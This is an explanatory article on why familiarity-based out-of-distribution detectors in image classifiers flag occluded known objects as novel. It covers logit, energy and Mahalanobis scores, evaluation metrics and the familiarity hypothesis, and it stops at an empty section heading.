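# False novelty alarms in familiarity-based out-of-distribution detectors

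## How a familiarity-based detector flags an input as new

An out-of-distribution detector is a component that should raise an alarm when an input belongs to none of the categories a system knows, but it can raise false alarms. For example, a camera system that has learned from thousands of pictures of dogs may report a dog behind a fence as an unknown object because the slats cover its muzzle, one ear and most of its legs.

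Detectors that raise false novelty alarms compute a number that is high when an input resembles the known classes (the categories in the classifier's training data), and they flag the input as new when the number is low. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) calls this number a familiarity score, a name that fits many methods.

Such a detector makes a false novelty error when it flags an input of a known class as new. It makes a missed novelty error when it accepts an input of a novel class, a category absent from training, as known. Dietterich (2021), in the lecture slides *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, describes an insect-counting project whose classifier sorts freshwater invertebrates into 54 classes with about 90% accuracy. The United States has some 1,200 species of freshwater insects, and field samples also contain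 pebbles, leaves and rubbish. A simple estimate in 2011 put both error rates at about 20% at the threshold that made them equal, and Dietterich considered the classifier unusable until someone dealt with the novel classes.

### From image to class scores

The network first turns an image x into a feature vector z, a list of numbers that is often several hundred long (384 in one network that Dietterich shows). Each number, called an activation, measures how strongly some learned pattern appears in the image. As a simplification, one activation might measure fur and another a pointed ear, though real learned features rarely match a single word.

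The classifier then computes a score for each known class k, called a logit, as a weighted sum of the features:

ℓₖ = wₖ₁z₁ + wₖ₂z₂ + … + wₖₙzₙ

Many networks also add a constant for each class. If the weight wₖⱼ is positive, increasing feature j raises the score for class k. A familiar feature here is a learned pattern whose presence raises the score of at least one known class.

To get probabilities, the network applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

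pₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

The classifier's probabilities are positive and sum to 1 over the known classes. There is no "none of these" class, so they sum to 1 whether the input is a dog, a hoverboard or random noise. Because this total can't distinguish new inputs from familiar ones, the detector instead reduces the features, logits or probabilities to a single familiarity score and compares it with a threshold.

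### Four familiarity scores

The oldest of the four scores here is the largest softmax probability:

maximum softmax probability = maxₖ pₖ

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed using a classifier's highest class probability to detect unfamiliar inputs, but warned that this probability is a poor measure of confidence. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise a top probability of 91% on average. Known inputs tend to get even higher values, so the score is useful only for comparing inputs.

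Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, left out the softmax:

maximum logit score = maxₖ ℓₖ

One reason to score inputs by the maximum logit instead of the top softmax probability is that the softmax spreads probability among classes that look alike. A classifier with hundreds of classes has many of these, so an ordinary picture of a known class, with nothing hidden, can get a low top probability and be flagged as new only because its exact class is hard to pick. In *Open-Set Recognition* (2021), Vaze and colleagues adopted the maximum logit for a different reason. Novel inputs tend to produce feature vectors of smaller magnitude, and the softmax normalises much of that magnitude away.

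Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, used all the logits at once. Energy in their definition is low for familiar inputs, so the familiarity score is its negative:

−E(x) = T · log Σₖ exp(ℓₖ/T)

The temperature T is a constant that controls how much the largest logit dominates the score. At T = 1, the score is a smoothed maximum that is at least the largest logit and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of classes.

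To illustrate these three scores, suppose a classifier has only three classes: dog, wolf and horse. For an image of a dog in full view, it outputs the logits 6, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are about 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 413.5. The maximum softmax probability is 403.4/413.5, or 0.976. The maximum logit is 6, and the negative energy is log 413.5, or 6.02. The table adds three variations.

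| Case | Logits (dog, wolf, horse) | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Negative energy, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in full view | 6, 2, 1 | 0.976 | 6 | 6.02 |
| Every logit halved | 3, 1, 0.5 | 0.821 | 3 | 3.20 |
| Every logit lowered by 3 | 3, −1, −2 | 0.976 | 3 | 3.02 |
| Dog that looks much like a wolf | 6, 5.8, 1 | 0.548 | 6 | 6.60 |

If a fence halved every activation in z, the logits would also halve (assuming no added constants), and all three scores would fall. If all the logits dropped by the same amount, the softmax score would stay the same because it depends only on the differences between logits. For the wolfish dog, by contrast, the softmax score falls sharply while the other two stay steady or rise. The choice of score therefore partly determines which known inputs raise false alarms.

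Liu and colleagues show that, at T = 1, the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability exactly equals the maximum logit minus the negative energy. As an example, they compare two images on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The softmax scores were nearly equal, at 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 for a street-view house number, but the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

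The fourth score bypasses the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector μₖ of each known class, and one covariance matrix C that records how features vary and move together around those means. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean:

Mahalanobis score = maxₖ [ −(z − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μₖ) ]

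The inverse covariance matrix scales each deviation relative to the normal spread. When features vary independently, a deviation of 2 adds 4 to the squared distance if the feature's variance is 1, but only 1 if its variance is 4. A dog whose feature vector lies near the dog mean scores close to zero, while one whose vector lies far from every class mean gets a large negative score.

Researchers still use these scores, both as methods and as baselines. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) takes the maximum logit and a softmax maximum with a temperature as its two representative logit-based scores, and ranks the softmax version as generally better. Hendrycks and colleagues found the reverse, so one ranking may not carry over to every model. *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) lists the energy score among the most frequently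 used, and rescales the logits for each image before computing it. In object detection, where a system draws boxes around objects and judges each box, *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) cites both the softmax baseline and the Mahalanobis method. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) benchmarked nearly 40 methods in *OpenOOD v1.5* and found that no single method performed best across data sets.

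### Where the threshold comes from

The detector flags an input as new when its familiarity score falls below a threshold, which can be set using known inputs alone. Dietterich describes the usual method, which scores images of the known classes that the classifier did not train on and sets the threshold so that the least familiar 5% fall below it. In his slides this is the 95% quantile, because he uses anomaly scores, which rise as familiarity falls. With 1,000 held-out images ranked by maximum logit, the threshold goes between the 50th and 51st lowest. If the threshold is 3.4, the dog in full view scores 6 and passes, but the same dog with halved logits scores 3 and triggers the alarm.

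The false-alarm rate, the share of known inputs that the detector flags at a given threshold, is then 5% on those 1,000 images. This is an average, and the rate can differ greatly between kinds of image. Suppose 40 of the images show a half-hidden animal, and 30 of those fall below the threshold. The other 20 of the 50 alarms come from the 960 clear images. The false-alarm rate is then 75% for half-hidden animals and about 2% for clear ones.

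Controlling missed novelty is harder, because the builder rarely has a fair sample of the novel classes. Dietterich describes a way round this that he worked out with colleagues. It needs a pile of unlabelled inputs from deployment and an estimate of α, the fraction of them that is novel. Let F₀ be the share of known inputs below some threshold and Fₘ the share of the unlabelled pile below it. The share of novel inputs below it, Fₐ, follows by subtraction:

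Fₐ = (Fₘ − (1 − α)F₀) / α

If a tenth of the pile is novel, and 12% of the pile falls below the threshold compared with 5% of known inputs, then known inputs below the threshold make up 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5% of the pile. The detector is therefore catching (0.12 − 0.045)/0.1 = 75% of the novel inputs. As Dietterich notes, the data do not generally determine α, the novel fraction of the pile, though one can estimate a lower bound for it under reasonable assumptions.

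The subtraction also assumes that known inputs in deployment look like the held-out ones. Suppose there are more fences in deployment, so that 7% of the known inputs now fall below the threshold. With the other figures unchanged, the detector catches 57% of the novelties, but the formula still gives 75% because it includes the extra false alarms as detected novelties.

### AUROC and FPR95

Instead of choosing a threshold, most papers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a random known input scores as more familiar than a random novel one. If three known images have familiarity scores of 6, 5 and 3 and two novel images have scores of 4 and 2, the known image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Papers often print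 the AUROC as a percentage. *SAM3-O2D2* (2026), a paper on novel objects inside detection boxes, reports 51.09% for a rival method on small objects and calls that near-chance.

The evidence for the maximum logit is largely its AUROC. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a network on Places365, which contains scene photographs in 365 classes, and tested it against five sources of novel images. The mean AUROC was 76.0% with the softmax score and 85.8% with the maximum logit. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are easy to tell apart, the two scores differed by 0.14 of a percentage point. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if look-alike classes caused the softmax score's lower AUROC on Places365.

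AUROC summarizes performance across every possible threshold, including many that no one would use. FPR95 is the false positive rate at a single threshold, where the true positive rate is 95%. Its meaning varies between papers because they differ on which inputs are "positive". Liu and colleagues call the known inputs positive, so their FPR95 is the share of novel inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of known inputs. Zhang and colleagues call the novel inputs positive, so their FPR95 is the share of known inputs that the detector flags when its threshold catches 95% of novel inputs. Dietterich also uses this second quantity, calls it the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, and rates it the most relevant to safety. The choice of positive class doesn't affect AUROC, which Hendrycks and Gimpel point out is unchanged when the labels are swapped and the sign of the score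 is reversed.

The choice of which class counts as positive greatly affects how FPR95 reflects false alarms on known inputs, such as a dog partly hidden by a fence. If known inputs are the positives, the false-alarm rate on the test set is 5% by construction. When half-hidden known animals are added to the test, the familiarity threshold drops until 95% of the known inputs pass again. The detector then misses more novel inputs, and a reader who looks only at FPR95 cannot tell why. If novel inputs are the positives, the same animals add directly to the reported false alarms. Before comparing two papers, it is safest to state in words what each paper's FPR95 measures.

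FPR95 can also improve while AUROC gets worse. In tests by Liu and colleagues with CIFAR-10 classes as known and house numbers as novel, switching from the softmax score to the energy score cut the share of novel images accepted as known (FPR95) from 48.49% to 35.59%, but AUROC fell slightly, from 91.89% to 90.96%.

### Missing familiarity and the older picture of outliers

The older explanation of why a low score should mean that an object is new is based on position. Each input is a point in feature space, the known classes form clusters, and a new kind of object lands away from them as an outlier. Thomas Dietterich and Alex Guyer illustrated this in 2022 with the iris measurements that the statistician Ronald Fisher made famous. Suppose a system is trained on the petal and sepal lengths of two species, *versicolor* and *virginica*. A flower of a third species, *setosa*, has much shorter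 petals than either, and it lies well apart from them on a plot of the two lengths. The Mahalanobis score applies the same idea to the features of a neural network.

The iris example works because someone chose measurements that apply to any iris, known or not. A classifier learns features to tell the known classes apart, and none of the features it learns may respond to what is distinctive about a new object. Dietterich and Guyer therefore proposed that detectors based on the maximum logit work mainly because novel objects lack the features of known classes, and much less because the network responds to anything new in them. They call this the familiarity hypothesis, and their experiments on image classifiers support it.

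A botanist who cannot see the petals of a *versicolor* flower leaves the petal length blank rather than recording zero, but an ordinary feature vector has no way to mark a value as missing. When a fence covers a dog's ear, the ear feature takes a low value, much as it would for an object without ears, and the dog logit loses whatever that feature would have added.

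## Why hiding familiar features triggers the alarm

The encoder is the part of the network that turns an image into the feature vector z. As an invented example, suppose it has four features: ears, muzzle, legs and fur. Each feature is 1 when the encoder finds the pattern and 0 when it doesn't. In the dog logit, ears have a weight of 2, muzzle 3, legs 1 and fur 2.

| Image | Ears, muzzle, legs, fur | Dog logit |
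|---|---|---|
| Dog in full view | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 8 |
| Dog with its muzzle behind a fence slat | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 2 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 5 |
| Unknown animal with a strange muzzle | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 2 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 5 |

The unknown animal has ears, legs and fur, but its muzzle is so unlike a dog's that the muzzle feature stays at 0. If dog is the highest-scoring class in all three rows, a detector with a threshold of 6 correctly flags the unknown animal but also flags the half-hidden dog. With a threshold of 4, it accepts both.

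A different score would not help here. The maximum logit, the softmax probability, the energy and the Mahalanobis distance are all functions of the feature vector z = E(x), where x is the image. If E(x) = E(x′), then s(E(x)) = s(E(x′)) for every score s. When the encoder outputs zero both when a feature is hidden and when the animal is different, a score can at best favor the more common cause. If there are nine half-hidden dogs for every unknown animal with this vector, accepting them all is right nine times in ten but misses every unknown animal. To do better, a detector needs information from outside z, such as the pixels where the muzzle should be.

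Identical vectors are the worst case. Real activations take many values, and a fence slat may leave some trace of its own in z. *A Representation Analysis of Image Anomaly Detection* (Dietterich, 2021) describes an attempt to measure how much information about novelty real feature vectors contain. Dietterich's group trained a ResNet-34 on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and treated the other four as novel. The maximum logit reached an AUROC of 0.776. The group then trained a random forest of 1,000 decision trees to classify the feature vectors as known or novel, using labelled examples of the novel classes, which a deployed detector would not have. This "oracle" reached 0.905. With 80 known and 20 novel classes from CIFAR-100, the maximum logit reached 0.717 and the oracle 0.789.

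So z contained much information that the maximum logit did not use, although Dietterich adds that a linear model can't easily extract it. Some information was also lost before z. When the group trained the network itself on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the forest reached 0.987. However, the oracle learned to separate ordinary pictures of known classes from pictures of novel ones, which is easier than separating a half-hidden dog from an unknown animal.

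### Which features novel images leave inactive

In the invented example, the unknown animal fails to activate a dog feature and activates nothing else in its place. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) checked whether real novel images do the same. They first counted activations in a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes. An image of a known class had about 10 features with an activation above 1, while an image of a novel class had about 6. Novel images also had fewer active features at every other threshold they tried, except among the very smallest activations.

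A count like this does not show whether the missing features belong to the object or its background. Dogs often stand on grass, for example, and an unfamiliar object might activate fewer features only because its background is unfamiliar. To find out which features depend on the object itself, Dietterich and Guyer used PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in which annotators have outlined each object.

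They kept only photographs with a single object and dropped the classes "person" and "chair" because these so often appear with other objects. That left 3,794 images, too few to train on, so they added 295,434 images of matching classes from ImageNet. Eight classes served as known (aeroplane, bicycle, bird, boat, dining table, dog, potted plant and train) and seven as novel (bottle, bus, car, cat, motorbike, sofa and television).

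For each photograph they then made a heavily blurred copy and pasted the blurred pixels over the object alone, leaving the background sharp. The difference between the activation of feature j before and after is the blurring effect:

BE(i, j) = zᵢⱼ − z̃ᵢⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the activation of feature j on the original image i, and z̃ᵢⱼ is its activation on the version with the object blurred. Averaging this difference over all images of class k scores how much feature j depends on objects of that class. Dietterich and Guyer call j a presence feature if the score is above 0.02, meaning its activation falls when the object is blurred, and an absence feature if the score is below −0.02, meaning its activation rises. A large change shows that a feature depends on the object, but a feature that doesn't change may still depend on it, because blurring leaves the object's outline in place and the feature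 may respond only to that.

Whether the class logit rises or falls also depends on the sign of the feature's weight, so there are four types of feature. A muzzle feature with a positive weight for dog is a positive presence feature. A feature that responds to smooth, textureless surfaces might have a negative weight for dog, which would make it a negative absence feature. Blurring the fur would raise its activation and lower the dog logit. The other two types raise the logit when the object is blurred. An example would be a whisker feature that is active on some dogs but has a negative weight for dog.

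A negative weight lowers its class relative to the others, because each feature's weights sum to almost zero across the classes. This is a result of how Dietterich and Guyer trained the model, starting the weights near zero and penalising large ones throughout. A weight's sign could otherwise be arbitrary, since the softmax depends only on differences between logits.

With the types defined, they could measure which features lower a novel image's score. Feature j contributes its weight times its activation, wⱼₖzᵢⱼ, to the logit of class k. They calculated each feature's shortfall by subtracting its contribution in the novel image from its average contribution over known images of the class. In the invented example, the shortfall is 3 for the muzzle and 0 for everything else, which accounts for the whole drop from 8 to 5. The table gives the shortfalls for image 838, which had the lowest maximum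 logit of all the novel images.

| Feature type | Weight for the class | Activation when the object blurs | Effect of blurring on the logit | Shortfall in image 838 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | positive | falls | lowers it | 6.232 |
| Negative absence | negative | rises | lowers it | 1.114 |
| Positive absence | positive | rises | raises it | 0.050 |
| Negative presence | negative | falls | raises it | 0.130 |

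The four shortfalls add up to 7.526. Positive presence features account for 83% of that, and negative absence features for most of the rest. Dietterich and Guyer had predicted this, because these are the two types of feature through which blurring a known object lowers its logit.

Image 838 was selected as an extreme case, so the pattern across all 857 novel images matters more. Positive presence features also accounted for nearly all of the variation in the novelty score across those images. The shortfall in these features was large in the images with the highest novelty scores and negative in those with the lowest, which means that the lowest-scoring novel objects activated the familiar features more strongly than an average known object does. The detector's accuracy rose and fell with this shortfall.

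Dietterich and Guyer classified features by how they respond when a known object becomes unrecognisable, and found that the same features carry the signal for novel objects. A slat across a dog's muzzle therefore affects the features whose weakness the detector treats as a sign of novelty. They predicted from this that occlusion would cause false alarms. Consistent with this, the AUROC of their PASCAL detector fell from 0.67 to 0.54 when they blurred the known objects.

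But the decomposition only divides up the logit, and a feature whose weight is close to zero adds almost nothing to the logit no matter how strongly a novel object activates it. The decomposition therefore explains why the maximum logit falls, but it doesn't rule out that something in z responds to the novel object. The detector studied is also rather weak, with an AUROC of 0.67 on clear images.

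### Why unfamiliar inputs produce weak features

The training objective is part of the explanation. Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. For a dog with logits of 6, 2 and 1 for dog, wolf and horse, that loss is about 0.025. Doubling every activation raises the logits to 12, 4 and 2 and reduces the loss to about 0.0004. Training therefore pushes the network towards larger activations on the training images, but not on images of anything else. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) gives this explanation for why the feature vector tends to be shorter for unseen images, but notes that people can construct unrecognisable or adversarial images that still activate the network's filters.

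Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) offer a fuller theory in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and in a trained network that matrix responds strongly to only a few directions. Features from training images lie mostly along those directions, but features from unfamiliar images lie partly outside them, and the multiplication shrinks the part outside. The losses compound from layer to layer. If each of five layers shrinks an unfamiliar image's feature vector by 20% relative to a training image's, the vector ends up about 33% as long as the training image's (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

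The remaining output comes largely from the constants that the network adds at each layer regardless of the input. Kang and colleagues find that these constants alone give a prediction close to the best one possible without using the image. For a classifier, that best prediction is the frequency of each class in the training data.

They measured both steps on a four-layer network for handwritten digits and on ResNet-20, a small network, for CIFAR-10 photographs. As they rotated the digits further or added more noise to the photographs, the features in the later layers kept shrinking, and a smaller part of each feature vector lay along the directions that the next layer responds to. Predictions drifted towards the constant much more widely, on eight data sets that included both text and images, but not on adversarial inputs.

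Kang and colleagues also prove a theorem for an idealised deep, wide network without bias terms, trained on a two-class problem with infinitely small steps. Each layer of such a network has a single privileged direction. If a group of inputs has an average length of at most some small ε along that direction at any one layer, the group's average output is at most a constant times ε plus a remainder term. Inputs from the training distribution must keep long feature vectors at every layer, or the network could not classify them by a clear margin. Kang and colleagues hypothesise, but do not prove, that unfamiliar inputs have little length along the privileged direction. Their measurements are consistent with this, but they say they can't yet specify when the effect will occur or how strong it will be.

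Their experiments tested covariate shift, a change in how inputs look that leaves the correct labels unchanged. A noisy photograph of a car, for example, is still a photograph of a car. The shrinkage that is supposed to indicate novel classes therefore also appeared in degraded pictures of known ones, which could cause false novelty alarms. The mechanism needs only features that fail to line up with the weights, whether or not the category is new, so one would expect a fence in front of the car or a badly cropped frame to have the same effect.

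*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) compares the maximum logit with the softmax score on ResNet-50, a mid-sized network. The two were nearly level at detecting new categories, with average AUROCs of 80.74% and 80.68%. The maximum logit was clearly better at separating ordinary photographs from ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes, at 86.71% against 80.53%. Wang and colleagues count this as success because they want to detect any shift. It is a drawback for someone who wants the system to accept a painted dog as a dog, because the maximum logit puts the painting further below the photographs and so closer to an alarm.

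They also found that the difference between known and novel images can appear at different depths in a network. In a ResNet-18 trained on four CIFAR-10 classes, the strongest early-layer activations were much the same for the six remaining classes as for the known ones, and differed only in later layers. Some images from other data sets, such as photographs of house numbers, produced clearly different activations in the early layers and more similar ones near the end. A network can therefore lose much of the difference between novel and known images before it reaches z.

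### Do novel inputs always have shorter feature vectors?

The norm, or length, of a feature vector is the square root of the sum of its squared activations. If novel inputs lack familiar features, their norms should be smaller, and several groups have found that they are. *Open-Set Recognition* tracked average norms on CIFAR-10 while a network trained, and the novel classes ended up with much smaller norms than the known ones (Dietterich and Guyer reproduce the plot). The norm alone also performed remarkably well there as a familiarity score. Wang and colleagues saw the same ordering on CIFAR-10 and on a set of bird photographs.

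Steve Cruz and colleagues reported the opposite in their work on PostMax, which divides the maximum logit by the norm. They justified the division by observing that novel inputs had larger norms than known ones. In *COSTARR* (2025), Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues now doubt that either ordering is general. They point out that in one plot in *Open-Set Recognition*, some known classes have smaller norms than the novel inputs and others have larger ones, and they conclude that there is no consistent pattern.

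The disagreement matters because a short vector can produce a low logit, but so can a long vector that points in a direction no class's weights favour. Suppose the invented detector has a fifth feature, scales, which it learned from a known lizard class and which has zero weight for dog. Suppose also that the unknown animal has a scaly muzzle.

| Image | Ears, muzzle, legs, fur, scales | Dog logit | Norm | Logit divided by norm |
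|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in full view | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Dog with its muzzle hidden | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 5 | 1.73 | 2.89 |
| Unknown animal with a scaly muzzle | 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |

The dog logit still can't separate the last two rows (assuming that the lizard logit stays below 5), but the vectors now differ, and dividing by the norm gives the half-hidden dog a higher score than the unknown animal. This helps a real detector if novel inputs activate features that belong to other classes, but it helps less if whatever hides a known object activates such features too. For example, a fence might activate a feature learned from pictures of cages.

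Rabinowitz and colleagues base their criticism of the familiarity hypothesis on such features. They argue that logit-based detectors respond only to missing familiar features because small weights in the last layer suppress everything else. Their own score, COSTARR, is designed to recover what the weights suppress. Their example is one ImageNet class in Hiera-H, a large recent network. Known images of the class had an average logit of 8.959, and the novel images that the network most confidently assigned to it averaged 8.143. The two groups were therefore hard to tell apart by logit, although their feature vectors looked quite different. This limits the hypothesis more than it refutes it, because the hypothesis can be correct about how the maximum logit works and still leave open how much novelty the rest of z could reveal.

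Their tests also cover larger networks than Dietterich and Guyer used. The table gives results for classifiers trained on ImageNet and tested with novel images from NINCO, a set that its makers checked for accidental overlap with ImageNet's classes. The measure is the area under the open-set classification rate curve, which is similar to AUROC except that a known image counts as a success only if the detector accepts it and the classifier names it correctly.

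| Network | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | PostMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.664 | 0.625 | 0.624 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.717 | 0.677 | 0.725 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 0.754 | 0.735 | 0.773 |
| ViT-H | 0.755 | 0.709 | 0.772 |
| Hiera-H | 0.760 | 0.706 | 0.784 |

If novel inputs had shorter feature vectors than known inputs, dividing by the norm would raise their relative scores and make detection worse. The division made almost no difference on ResNet-50. It improved the result by 0.038 to 0.078 on the four bigger networks, so a long feature vector was not a reliable sign of familiarity there. The softmax score, which discards much of the vector's magnitude, also beat the maximum logit on all five networks. Some of its lead may come from the measure, since images that the classifier gets wrong often have a low softmax probability too.

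Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, think that earlier reports of smaller norms rest mostly on simple networks trained for a very long time, and that the finding does not hold generally. Yet in SwinV2-B, a strong modern network they examine closely, a large share of the NINCO images had comparatively small norms. A builder can't infer the ordering of norms from a network's age or size, and has to measure them on the network in question for clear known objects, half-hidden known objects and novel objects.

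Some training methods impose the ordering by teaching the network to give small feature vectors to a stock of outlier images, the "known unknowns". In *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) tested such methods on small data sets and on ImageNet. The methods did well on the small data sets. On ImageNet, where some outliers look much like known classes, the feature vectors of those known classes shrank too, and scores that depend on magnitude made the damage worse. A network can therefore learn to give a small feature vector to a known object even when nothing hides it. Van den Bergh and colleagues conclude that when training includes outliers of this kind, results on small data sets do not predict results on large ones.

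### Maximum logit against Mahalanobis distance

Dietterich and Guyer also predicted that the maximum logit would outperform the Mahalanobis distance if the useful signal is the absence of features that a particular class should have. The maximum logit weights each feature separately for each class, so muzzles can matter for dogs and not for trains. The Mahalanobis distance uses a single covariance matrix, so it weights a feature the same way for every class. On their five data sets, the maximum logit did better by a wide margin.

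| Data set | Known / novel classes | AUROC, maximum logit | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 / 4 | 0.883 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 / 10 | 0.757 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette | 6 / 4 | 0.814 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet, easy novel classes | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.818 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, hard novel classes | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.732 | 0.515 |

The first three rows are averages over five random splits into known and novel classes, with standard deviations between 0.03 and 0.07, so chance is unlikely to explain the gaps. The ImageNet rows are from single runs. Even after the CIFAR-100 network was trained on 80 auxiliary classes, the distance reached only 0.588, compared with 0.886 for the maximum logit.

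The paper's comparison of DICE, a method by Sun and Li, with the maximum logit also fits the hypothesis. DICE sets 90% of the last layer's weights to zero, including all the negative ones, and keeps those that normally contribute most to the logits of known images. Its AUROC was within about 0.04 of the maximum logit's on every data set and slightly higher on the hard ImageNet classes, at 0.7327 against 0.7317. Evidently, a detector can perform almost as well by checking for a limited number of expected features.

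The value of 0.454 for ImageNette is below chance, so the novel images tended to lie closer to a class mean than the known images did, the reverse of the iris example. Dietterich and Guyer's plots of feature space suggest how this can happen. Training pulls the known classes outwards into separate clusters, while the novel images stay near the middle, where an input with few active features is not especially far from any cluster.

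The comparison supports their account of DenseNet-100 and ResNet-34, both small networks by current standards, but its result has not generalized to all distance-based detection. Müller and Hein describe the Mahalanobis distance as erratic but among the most effective scores for detectors built on ImageNet classifiers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, a detector built on a vision transformer (ViT-B16, trained with a particular augmentation recipe) accepted 31.3% of the NINCO images as known. One built on SwinV2-B, the more accurate classifier, accepted 58.2%.

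Müller and Hein trace the difference to the norms, or lengths, of the feature vectors. The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of feature vectors and that all the clouds have the same shape, so the norms within a class should hardly vary. In the vision transformer, the norms were roughly as expected. In SwinV2-B, they varied far too much, both within and between classes, and the score depended largely on them. Inputs with long vectors looked novel and inputs with short vectors looked familiar, whether or not they were. Artificially lengthening the vectors of novel images improved detection, and shortening them made it worse. Plain black or single-colour images, which produce very little activation, were often classed as familiar.

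On a network like SwinV2-B, weak features can have the opposite effect from the one in the dog example. If hiding a dog's muzzle mainly shortens the image's feature vector, the Mahalanobis score may well rise and prevent an alarm. But the same detector would also miss novel objects that produce weak features. This is an extrapolation from Müller and Hein's results on novel and blank images, as they did not test hidden objects.

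Their remedy is to divide every feature vector by its norm before computing the class means and the covariance matrix, which keeps only the vector's direction. This improved the Mahalanobis score consistently across 44 ImageNet models, and with one of them, ConvNeXtV2-L, the share of NINCO images accepted as known fell to 18.4%. Normalisation only partly solves the problem of half-hidden objects. If a fence halved every activation, the normalised vector would not change. But if the fence sets the muzzle feature to zero and leaves the others unchanged, the direction changes, and the dog's vector still moves away from the dog mean.

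Distance scores have also outperformed classifier confidence outside everyday photography. *RSAJEV* (2026) compares the two on remote-sensing images, measuring an image's distance from stored examples of each class. With a model trained only on the 14 known classes, classifier confidence reached an AUROC of 0.76, and both the Mahalanobis score and a simpler similarity to class prototypes did better. The 2022 ranking is therefore specific to the networks Dietterich and Guyer tested, and anyone choosing between the two scores has to repeat the comparison on their own network.

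## Deciding which inputs should count as new

A detector's false-alarm rate depends on which inputs it should flag, and researchers disagree about this. Suppose dogs are a known class, and a detector flags 40 of 100 pictures of half-hidden dogs. The classifier labels 50 of the 100 correctly, and the detector flags 10 of those 50. If the detector should flag only new classes, all 40 flags are false alarms, and the rate is 40%. If it should also flag known objects that the classifier gets wrong, only the 50 correctly labeled pictures should pass, and the rate is 10/50, or 20%. If it should flag any unusual-looking picture, there are no false alarms, but the detector has missed 60 pictures.

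### Why the rule has to come first

Designers of a detector have to choose which inputs should count as new, because no method can guarantee better than chance performance at detecting anything that differs from the training data. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves this by treating detection as a statistical test. The test reduces each input x to a score φ(x) and uses only that score to decide whether to flag x. Known inputs come from a distribution P. If a non-negligible share of them have the same score as other inputs, there is some distribution Q, different from P, whose inputs the test flags exactly as often as known ones, so it does no better than guessing at telling the two apart. This is true even if the score uses perfect knowledge of P.

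The proof constructs Q by moving probability between inputs that have the same score. For example, suppose the known inputs are five dog photographs and their mirror images, all equally common, and each photograph gets the same score as its mirror image. Let Q contain only the five left-facing dogs, each twice as common as before. A threshold that flags the lowest-scoring pair flags 20% of the known inputs and 20% of the inputs from Q. Any other threshold also flags equal shares, so the AUROC is 0.5.

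"Different from the training data" is too broad a definition of new. Left-facing dogs come from a different distribution, but hardly anyone would want an alarm for them, so the builder has to decide which differences matter. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath add that every score gains power against some distributions by losing it against others, so comparing two scores makes sense only once the relevant distributions are fixed. Fixing them doesn't guarantee that any score will work, since an unknown animal with the same feature vector as a half-hidden dog, for example, is still as hard to detect as before.

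### Semantic shift and covariate shift

Most rules for labelling inputs as new distinguish semantic shift, in which the inputs come from novel classes, from covariate shift. Covariate shift changes the distribution of images, p(x), but not the probability of each label given the image, p(y|x).

The boundary between a new class and an unusual member of a known class depends on how finely one divides the classes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, give the example of a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles. If it has learned to separate animals from vehicles, a cat is arguably just an unusual member of the animal class. They met similar problems when they collected pictures of classes missing from ImageNet-1K, the standard set of 1,000 classes. "Frozen dessert" is not one of the 1,000, but it includes ice cream, which is. People can hardly tell a violin from a viola unless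 the two are side by side. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky removed broader and narrower versions of the known classes, then spent 20 hours choosing 637 classes that a person could tell apart from the known ones.

Light occlusion is ordinary covariate shift, but heavy occlusion can remove the information that the label depends on. If a fence hides all of a dog except a patch of brown fur, the picture could also show a wolf or a horse, and p(y|x) is spread over all three. The dog's owner knows the right label, but it can't be recovered from the picture.

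### Three labelling rules

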